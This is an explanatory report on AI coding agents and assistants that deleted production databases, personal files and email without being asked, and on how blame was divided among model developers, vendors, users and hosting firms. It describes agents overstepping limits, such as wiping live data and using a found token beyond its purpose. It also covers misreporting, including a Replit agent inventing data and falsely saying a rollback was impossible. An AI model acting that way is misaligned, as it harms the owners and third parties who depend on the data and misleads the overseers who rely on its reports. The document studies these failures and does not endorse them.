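# AI agents that took destructive or unrequested actions, and who was held responsible

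## What counts as an unrequested action and what it means to assign blame

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or making payments. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which can only produce text, an agent can change things outside the conversation, and it sometimes changes things that nobody asked it to touch. In July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live company database. Other agents and assistants have wiped personal files, bought goods nobody ordered, published attacks on strangers and broken into outside companies' computers.

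An unrequested action is one that an agent takes without a request or approval from anyone responsible for the agent, and without being induced by an attacker. Deciding who should answer for it is hard, partly because "blame" can mean several things and partly because half a dozen companies and people may be involved in a single command.

### How an instruction becomes a command

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. When the user types a request, the agent program adds standing instructions, a list of the available tools and some facts about the machine, and sends all of this to the model as text. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back.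 The loop repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

The model produces text, and the surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions described in that text, including any changes to the disk. The two parts can come from different companies. For example, a user can connect the Codex program to any model service that offers a compatible interface.

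An agent's commands can affect anything the user has given it access to, which is often a great deal. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent can run any command its user could run from the same terminal. If the user's saved passwords give access to the live customer database, the agent can access it too. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so the user can reverse the edit, but these snapshots don't cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. In long sessions, the harness compresses the conversation when it grows too large, and detailed instructions from early on can be lost, conceivably including a warning to leave something alone.

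OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide for Codex users, describes two settings that limit this reach. The sandbox setting controls which files and resources commands can access. In one mode the agent can only read files, in another it can edit inside the project folder, and in a mode named "danger-full-access" it runs without restriction. The approval policy controls when the agent must ask before going further, and a user can set it to "never". Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command tool that ships with the product, so tools the user connects from elsewhere need their own safeguards.

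People approve most of the permission prompts that AI agents show them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the acceptance rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. A classifier, a second AI model that reviews each proposed action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change, and the testers were not working on their own code. People guarding their own servers may well do better. Even so, a user's approval is weak evidence that they understood what the agent would do.

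In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default reviewer for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers, and OpenAI offers a similar reviewer in Codex. A deletion that the classifier allows can still count as unrequested, because no person has approved it. A user who accepts this mode hands over routine checking, but does not seem to agree in advance to every mistake the classifier makes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach, Anthropic found that its classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but treated a vague remark by the user as consent.

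### Where the request ends

The usual difficulty is that consent is vague, because users rarely list what is off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as "overeager" if it falls outside what the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and either changes something or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of passwords. The paper's leading example is a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one has a name that makes it look outdated but holds the only copy of the passwords to a live system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four products tested deleted the password file.

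An agent can complete its task and still exceed its authority, so Qu and colleagues treat overstepping as a question of authorisation, separate from incompetence. Their definition depends mostly on the word "implicitly", and they tested how much explicit limits matter. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it did so in 17.1% of runs when they removed that passage and left the rest of the prompt identical.

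*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour in coding agents, offers a workable standard for actions the prompt doesn't address. Graders mark an outcome as unintended if the user did not explicitly request it, a careful and competent agent could have done the job without it, it breaches a normal expectation about safety or context, and it came about through a plausible overreach. Deleting temporary files that the task generated may be part of the request, but deleting unrelated files in the same temporary folder goes beyond it. The comparison with a careful and competent agent resembles the test courts use to decide whether a person was careless.

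Anthropic distinguishes between unrequested actions caused by overeagerness, where the agent takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, by honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, and by misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own. One engineer asked for a clean-up of old branches, which are parallel copies of a code project, and the agent started deleting the shared copies on the server. When a user wrote "cancel my job", an agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) similarly distinguishes overeagerness from scheming, on the grounds that an overeager agent is still working towards the user's goal. It cites OpenAI's report that its model GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a job that the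 user had only asked it to keep alive.

It can be unclear whether a user has requested any action at all. Lim and Neo continued 100 real coding sessions with messages that only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow, and recorded whether the agent did more than inspect the code. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. Overreach in their audits was mostly mild, and about seven in ten continuations received the lowest possible overreach score.

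### Bad instructions, hijacks and wrong answers

Some harms resemble unrequested actions but raise different questions about fault. The clearest case is an agent that faithfully carries out a bad instruction. If a user orders the deletion of a folder and has forgotten that it holds the only copy of the accounts, the agent did what the user told it to do. The case is less clear when the user approved a step without asking for it. Anthropic re-graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged, scoring how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those run under manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those run under the classifier. In the manual sessions, the user had, at least formally, a chance to refuse. Approval may mean that an action doesn't strictly count as unrequested,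 yet be little evidence of who was morally at fault.

In a hijack, an outsider induces the agent's action. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The attacker is the obvious culprit, and any remaining dispute is over who should have guarded against the attack. Hijacks need no technical skill. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts and broad control of their own machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. One researcher asked an agent that belonged to somebody else to keep a secret, and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting mail, so it suggested resetting the whole account. She approved twice, and it wiped its own mail setup. This counts as a hijack because an outsider probing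 for weaknesses induced the action and the owner hadn't asked for it.

A wrong answer that a person acts on is a separate case, because the harm also depends on that person's decision. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in its catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed incidents. It counts 380 in which the agent acted and 36 in which a person acted on its output, and it flags 113 as debatable on this distinction. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger relied on a chatbot's mistaken account of the airline's refund rules, and the tribunal had to decide whose statement it was. The same question of attribution still arises when software deletes or buys something.

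### The parties around an agent

The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and the vendor is the company that sells or runs the agent product. One company can be both, as Anthropic is with Claude Code. The user is the person or firm that gives the agent its task and access. A deploying business provides an agent or chatbot to its own customers, as an airline does on its website. The infrastructure provider owns the servers, storage or interfaces the agent acts on. A third party is someone harmed by an agent they never chose to deal with.

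Real arrangements do not always fill every role. In the laboratory of Shapira and colleagues, the models came from Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and the machines came from the hosting company Fly.io. The harness was OpenClaw, which is free and open-source, so nobody had sold the owners an agent. Outsiders also had a stake, since one agent gave a stranger who asked a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

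### Four senses of blame

Blaming someone for harm can mean that they caused it, are morally at fault, are legally liable, or end up with the cost. Each of these can apply to a different party, as in the following hypothetical case. A bookkeeping firm asks an agent to free disk space on its server, and the agent deletes a client's archive. The developer's model generated the delete command, so causal blame falls on the developer. The vendor had received several complaints about similar deletions and still shipped the product without a confirmation step, so it is the most likely candidate for moral fault. The firm had promised the client in writing to preserve the archive, so the client can most easily sue the firm. But the same agreement limits what the firm owes to one month's fees, and rebuilding the archive costs fifty times as much, so the client bears nearly all of the loss.

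A small change to the facts can shift one kind of blame without affecting the others. If the firm's own staff had switched off the confirmation step, much of the moral fault would pass to the firm. If the infrastructure provider had a recent copy and restored it free of charge, almost no cost would remain, but the vendor would have behaved just as badly.

Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be responsible for the wiped mail setup: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the makers of the framework, and the provider of the model. They write that the answer depends on whether one asks how people assign blame (psychology), how they ought to (philosophy), or how legal systems settle fault in practice. They conclude that responsibility for agents is currently neither clearly attributable nor enforceable. That conclusion fits the moral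 question but goes too far for the psychological and legal ones. In their own case, the burden of repair clearly fell on the owner, who reinstalled the mail software by hand. Courts also routinely assign liability when moral fault is divided among many parties.

### The legal ideas

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, including any limit on what one side can owe the other. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone who was owed that care, whether or not the two had a contract. Product liability is a producer's legal responsibility for harm from a defective product, in many legal systems without proof of carelessness. Attribution is the legal step of treating a machine's act or statement as that of a person or company. Damages are money that a court orders one party to pay for another's loss. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something.

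None of these can be used against the agent itself, because software has no legal personality and so cannot own money or be sued. The fullest recent treatment, by a group of English lawyers called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which deals with unintended harms. The law firm Freshfields summarises its starting point as being that AI systems cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on others. The Taskforce concluded in July 2026 that existing English law can generally manage this without a special regime for AI. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out that the Taskforce's statement is guidance and does not bind courts.

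According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce also found that a business cannot escape responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. The developers' protection depends largely on whether a harm was unforeseeable, and each published case of an agent deleting a database makes the next one harder to describe that way.

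Proposals to give AI systems legal personality have met resistance. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on a bill that would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank that raises an economic objection. Creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner could divide a business among many such entities, each with too little money to pay for the harm it does. Under current law, a person or company bears the loss from an unrequested action, and if no claim succeeds, the loss stays with whoever suffered it.

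### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence are relevant to who has actually borne such losses. First-hand accounts by the people affected describe the sequence of events in detail, but from one side. Company disclosures draw on logs that no outsider has, but the company chooses which incidents to publish. Incident collections show what kinds of failure occur but can't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Kumar and colleagues add that a quotation in their registry proves only that a source made a claim, and they distinguish realised harm, which a real party suffered, from harm that researchers showed to be possible.

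Contract terms record who agreed in advance to bear a loss, though companies sometimes pay more than they owe. Court rulings settle disputes between specific parties on the evidence those parties presented, and may or may not guide other courts. Statutes set the rule before a dispute arises, and some long predate AI agents. Experiments can isolate a cause by changing one condition at a time, usually where no real data or money is at risk.

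## Production databases and services damaged by coding agents

The most detailed first-hand accounts of unrequested actions concern coding agents that damaged a live system. Programmers call the live system "production", to distinguish it from the "development" and "staging" copies where they test changes. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted the production databases of three small organisations, and an agent reportedly interrupted a service at Amazon's cloud division. All three organisations eventually recovered their data, so the later arguments were mostly about whose mistake it had been.

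### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app on Replit. He posted daily on X about "vibe coding" the app, which means describing it in ordinary language and leaving the code to an agent. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he complained on 17 July that the agent kept covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and a day later he announced that it had deleted his production database.

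SaaStr later published its own account. At the time, a Replit app used a single database for both testing and live data, and the agent could write to it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so this one existed only as text in the conversation. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

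The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back to an earlier one. He discovered that the rollback worked, on 19 July according to Particle News, and it restored all the records. The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion, because if Lemkin had believed it and started again from nothing, he would have lost data that Replit still held.

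Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July. Fortune quotes him calling the deletion "unacceptable" and something that should never be possible. He did not blame Lemkin, and said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents. He promised separate development and production databases and a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. Particle News also reports an apology and a refund offer, apparently as a goodwill gesture.

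Replit seems to have kept its main promise, which was to separate development databases from production ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that separate databases entered beta testing that month, and according to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. However, when a user publishes an app, Replit copies structural changes, including deleted tables, from the development database to production. A bad deletion could presumably still reach live data this way, but only after a person chose to publish.

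The Stack questioned Lemkin's version, pointing out that he never published his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. It thought "production" was too grand a word for a quickly built pet project. It also found the rollback feature described in Replit's introductory guide. This is a fair objection to Lemkin's belief that the data was gone for good, but it has little bearing on the deletion. Lemkin partly accepted the objection, telling Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's claim. On the shared database, SaaStr asked "Our fault?" in its account and answered that the team had never imagined such a design. Masad did not agree that users should know better, though he had a commercial incentive to. Lemkin went on using Replit after what he called "mega improvements", SFist (2025) reported.

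### DataTalks.Club and the missing state file

Alexey Grigorev took nearly all the blame for a similar loss seven months later. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data and machine learning, and he described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. The course platform ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. He managed it with Terraform, a program that builds servers and databases from a written description and keeps a record of what it has built, called a state file. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in that file, so the damage it does depends on which state file is in the folder.

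On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website on the same infrastructure. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects apart, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform did not detect the existing platform and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those.

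While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over an archive of his old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. When the piecemeal deletions ran into difficulty, the agent said it would use `terraform destroy` instead because that would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev found this logical and let the agent proceed. The command deleted the database, servers and network, along with the automatic snapshots he was relying on as backups.

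He bought a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and got an answer in about 40 minutes. AWS had kept a snapshot that he could not see from his own account, and restored it about a day after the deletion. One table in it held 1,943,200 rows of course data.

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote. He had delegated commands he should have reviewed, relied on backups he had never fully tested, and left the database too easy to delete. He now lets Claude Code draft Terraform plans but runs every command himself.

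In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he repeated that he doesn't think Claude is to blame. He also said he had been running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, which increases his share of the responsibility. But he had explicitly told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything, which increases the agent's share too. He said that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run the command. This suggests that the agent made a mistake he would have avoided, although he gave it the opportunity to make it.

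The two accounts also differ on how Grigorev came to accept the command. In the original post, the agent announces the command and he doesn't stop it. In the interview, the agent suggests the command because deleting things one by one is "boring", and he thinks, "Let's nuke it." The post is probably closer to the agent's words, since it was written within days of the incident and the interview reads like a paraphrase from memory. In both accounts, he approved the command, at least tacitly, without realizing it would delete the course platform.

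Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* attributed it to improper supervision. Both agree with Grigorev but relied on his account, so they add little independent evidence that he was right.

### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway

Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS sells booking software to car rental firms, blamed his suppliers after a coding agent destroyed the company's production data. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he kept his data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found mismatched login credentials and tried to solve the problem by deleting a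 Railway volume, which is roughly a disk in the cloud.

The agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also authorised deletions. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the production database within nine seconds, along with the backups attached to the volume. Railway's interface did not require confirmation.

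Crane had to use a copy that was three months old. The next morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent that Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though sources disagree about the date. In a post on Saturday 25 April, Crane dated the deletion to "yesterday" and described 23 April as the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives the 24th. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) files the case under 27 April, perhaps because press coverage began around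 then.

Crane said less about the model than about Cursor or Railway. He quoted the agent's admission that it had broken its rules, but left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post. He argued that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions while relying on written instructions that a model can ignore. He cited a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent ran commands after its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were built into its architecture. Railway deleted volumes without confirmation, issued tokens with unlimited permissions, and stored backups on the same volume as the data.

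Crane did not list any failures of his own, but PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is a reasonable defence for the token but a weaker one for the backups, because he quotes Railway's documentation warning that wiping a volume deletes them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X held PocketOS at least partly responsible.

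Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, quickly replied to Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained for the company that Railway's dashboard delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours so that users could undo it, but the agent had called an older interface that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. Abdelwahab disputed the claim that all tokens had unlimited permissions, since customers could create narrower ones, but admitted that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

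He also disputed the claim about backups. Railway keeps separate disaster copies offsite for every customer, and he wrote that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. If so, Crane's complaint about the recovery is stronger, because Railway had the data all along but still couldn't tell him, more than 30 hours after the deletion, whether it could get the data back. Most of the damage to the rental firms came during that wait.

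Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS recovered. Abdelwahab says that the company has all its data. After Crane passed on the news from Cooper, Tom's Hardware reported that the data had been restored "apparently in full." The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says that Cooper restored the data within an hour on Sunday evening, but also that a three-month gap remained. The claim of a gap probably comes from Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. The Deep Dive adds that neither Anthropic nor Cursor, which Crane had accused, had commented publicly.

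TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* faults PocketOS for running the agent against live infrastructure, while Crane insists that the task was in staging. Both can be true, because the agent was working in staging but could access a token that also worked in production.

### Amazon and Kiro

The Amazon case has no first-hand account. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI coding tool* says four sources told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior Amazon employee, also quoted by The Stack, called two such outages "small but entirely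 foreseeable". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to review the changes.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user configures it otherwise (PYMNTS, *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*).

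The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Overly broad permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Gizmodo made a similar objection, that a person could have made the same error but an AI agent made this one. Amazon's argument still has some force, because a properly restricted role would have prevented the deletion whether an engineer or an agent attempted it. Settling the matter would require knowing whether a competent engineer, given the same task and permissions, would have considered deleting the environment, which Amazon did not address.

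Amazon sold the tool, employed the user and owned the infrastructure, so any fault lay inside Amazon. By calling the incident "user error", it blamed an engineer's configuration rather than a product it was selling to other companies. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, which suggests that its procedures had also been too loose.

Outsiders can't check either version. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published its internal report, and the engineer's instructions to Kiro remain unknown. The number of incidents is also in dispute. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so Amazon seems to accept that something happened.

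### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane presented the PocketOS agent's written confession as the agent "on the record", and Lemkin posted screenshots of the Replit agent admitting to a catastrophic error. Both confessions were generated the same way as the agents' other output. When a user asks why the agent deleted something, the model generates a plausible reply from the conversation so far, including the instructions and the commands already run. The conversation contains no record of the computation that produced the delete command, so the model cannot draw on one.

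*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how models explain themselves, makes the same argument, that a model produces an explanation by the same process as any other answer and has no special access to how it reached its earlier answer. The paper adds that a model's tendency to please the user can lead it to give coherent but misleading reasons.

Only some of the statements in the PocketOS confession can be checked. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, which anyone with the transcript can verify. It also wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, which could be checked against the log of its commands. But no log can show whether it really "guessed", as it claimed, that the deletion would affect only staging. The agent also overstated its guilt when it said that it had violated every principle it was given. The rule it quoted in support prohibits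 destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and does not mention cloud storage.

The Replit agent's admissions have similar problems. It said it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", but the app was only nine days old. It had also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Anyone who accepts its confession of fault needs a reason to trust it more than the claim about the rollback.

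The way users ask for an explanation probably affects the answer. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had berated the agent and told it to write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team. A Gizmodo writer doubts, in *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*, that a chatbot involved in a serious mistake can divide the blame accurately, and says such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own.

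Models can defend an error just as fluently. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) asked three language models to explain the actions of a separate agent that adjusted electricity generation to demand. The models rationalised the agent's objectively wrong actions in 80–95% of cases, with 20 cases per model. This shows that a convincing explanation of a wrong action can fail to identify what went wrong. It doesn't measure how reliable confessions are, because the models were older and were explaining another system's behaviour.

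*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, argues that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. That would make such explanations useful on average, but someone trying to assign blame for a particular deletion would still need to verify the agent's explanation of it.

An agent's confession can also become part of the human account. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat the details with caution because the chatbot had supplied some of them. Crane writes that the agent deleted the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch, a word the confession also uses, in quotation marks. News reports then repeated this motive as part of the story. The request sent to Railway is much better evidence because Crane and Railway published the same command.

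### Owners and vendors as witnesses

The owners and vendors could remember what they did, but they all had something to gain from how they told it. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he posted, and his own customers were asking what had happened to their bookings. He quotes Cooper's reply on X, then complains later in the same post that Cooper had not responded publicly. Lemkin was writing for a large audience that was following the experiment daily. Grigorev, by contrast, had some reason to conclude that the tools are sound if people use them carefully, because he teaches Terraform and AI engineering and promoted his courses in the same newsletter in which he blamed himself.

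The vendors were defending their products. Much of Abdelwahab's article advertises Railway's own tools for agents, and he says that with one of them it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue". Masad's apology also announced new features. Admissions against the speaker's own interest and facts that both sides report deserve more weight than accusations. Masad's concession about Replit's design and Abdelwahab's about the confusing tokens are therefore stronger evidence than either company's claims about its improvements.

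Hardly anyone blamed the model's developer. Anthropic's models were involved in all three database deletions, since The Stack reports that Replit's agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Yet Lemkin blamed Replit, Grigorev blamed himself, and Crane mainly blamed Railway. This is probably because an owner can see a missing confirmation step and a vendor can fix it within days, whereas a model's tendency to overreach shows up only over many runs. Qu and colleagues found that tendency by repeating tasks under controlled conditions, which the owner of a deleted database can't do. The owners' accounts may therefore understate the developer's share of the responsibility.

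Permissions played a part in all four cases, since an agent that couldn't alter production would have done no damage there. But a different party could have restricted the agent's access each time, so "misconfigured permissions" describes the cause without establishing who was at fault. Only Replit could have separated its customers' databases. Grigorev could have separated his own projects, as Claude had advised. Crane could have kept the token away from the agent, and Railway could have made a narrower token the obvious choice. Amazon controlled both the permissions and the review procedure in its case.

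The damage from each mistake then depended on backups. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) observe in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?* that in all three database cases the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. None of the owners had set up that layer, and two learned of it only after the deletion. The interruptions still caused harm. Lemkin lost time and was offered a refund. Grigorev took on a larger cloud bill, and his students went without their course platform for a day. The car rental firms, which had never chosen to deal with Cursor, Railway or Anthropic, spent a Saturday reconstructing their bookings by hand.

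## Personal files deleted by AI assistants and who bore the loss

The owners of the deleted databases got their data back because a company held a copy that the agent could not reach. Files on a personal computer often have no such copy, so recovering them depends on the user's own backups. Some of the people in these cases seem to have made none.

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Anuraag Gupta lost files in July 2025 to Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs in a terminal. The technology news site Slashdot describes him as a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware who called himself a "curious product manager" and not a developer. He asked the agent to move the files from his earlier coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". When he looked for the folder on his desktop, it wasn't there.

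The agent ran `mkdir`, which creates a folder, and then a series of commands to move the files into it. The first command apparently failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file into a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the name meant for the folder. Each later file then takes the same name and replaces the one before it. Gupta explained in a blog post that only the last file survived. If the agent had listed the new folder's contents after the first move, it would have found the mistake while nearly all the files were intact.

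Gemini's diagnosis was partly right. It wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later moves as successful. But it also wrote that the files had gone to an unknown location, which suggests they might still be on the disk, when most had been overwritten. It added that its security restrictions, which normally limit the damage an agent can do, stopped it from searching for the files outside the project folder.

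The loss was probably small, because Gupta was running a test. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, he had read about Jason Lemkin's trouble with Replit and set up a test environment to see how Gemini CLI handled files on Windows. He also wrote about the failure on the code-sharing site GitHub. The AI Incident Database lists Google as the "alleged" developer and deployer, which identifies the product's maker but is not a finding that Google was at fault.

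### Claude Code and the linked folders

In September 2026 a developer reported a much larger loss, described most fully in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). He was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. He told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which he called the "mirror".

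The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that holds no files and points to a folder elsewhere, in this case to the developer's live files. A program can safely delete a junction by removing only the pointer. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the files they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were due for deletion anyway and 48,218 were live. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. The agent then told the developer, whom it addressed as Craig, to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

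The deletion also destroyed the file contents that Git had stored for the project. Git keeps old versions of files on the same disk, and other copies exist only if the user sends them to another machine. Git's index, roughly a list of the files, survived and still listed thousands of files that Git could no longer restore.

Craig's Reddit post about this drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. According to a bot that summarises discussions there, the community had savaged him for ignoring basic development practices. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, also for TechRadar, calls the incident a "classic case of FAFO", slang for getting the predictable result of a reckless act. Some replies advised him to use Git, which he was already using. A better criticism, reported in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, is that he had no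 remote backup.

Craig could have recovered the files from a remote backup, but the lack of one did not cause the deletion. He had asked for a test copy to protect the live files and had told the agent not to touch them. If he built the test copy himself using pointers to the live files, he left a way to reach them through it, though a careful engineer would have checked for pointers before deleting thousands of files. The story rests on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, and the exact counts probably came from the agent's own report.

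Tom's Hardware reported two similar accidents in August 2026. In one, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory, the folder that holds all of a person's files, for a temporary backup and wiped it. It explained, "Sorry, typo". *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the other loss to a "variable collision", in which two parts of a script use the same variable, or named placeholder, for different folders, so a deletion can hit the wrong one. Anthropic's safety system had also switched the session to a lesser model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion. If the switch contributed to the loss, the user could hardly have planned for it, since the vendor changed the model in the middle of the job.

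### An inbox and a forgotten instruction

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, a free and open-source harness, deleted email belonging to Summer Yue. Yue is an alignment director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) lists the deletion among its prominent examples of agents causing harm by mistake.

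The documented cause was that the agent summarised its history to shorten a long session and the summary left out an instruction, so the model generated its next commands without it. In the Replit case, by contrast, Lemkin's warnings were part of the conversation and the agent overrode them. A restriction outside the conversation, such as a mail login without permission to delete, would have stayed in force after the summary.

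Yue had few people she could ask for compensation. The company behind the underlying model had not designed the way OpenClaw shortened its history. The others who could be held responsible were the volunteers who wrote OpenClaw and gave it away, and Yue herself, who connected it to her email. Her experience also weakens the idea that these accidents mostly happen to people who don't understand the technology.

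### A syllabus and a television season

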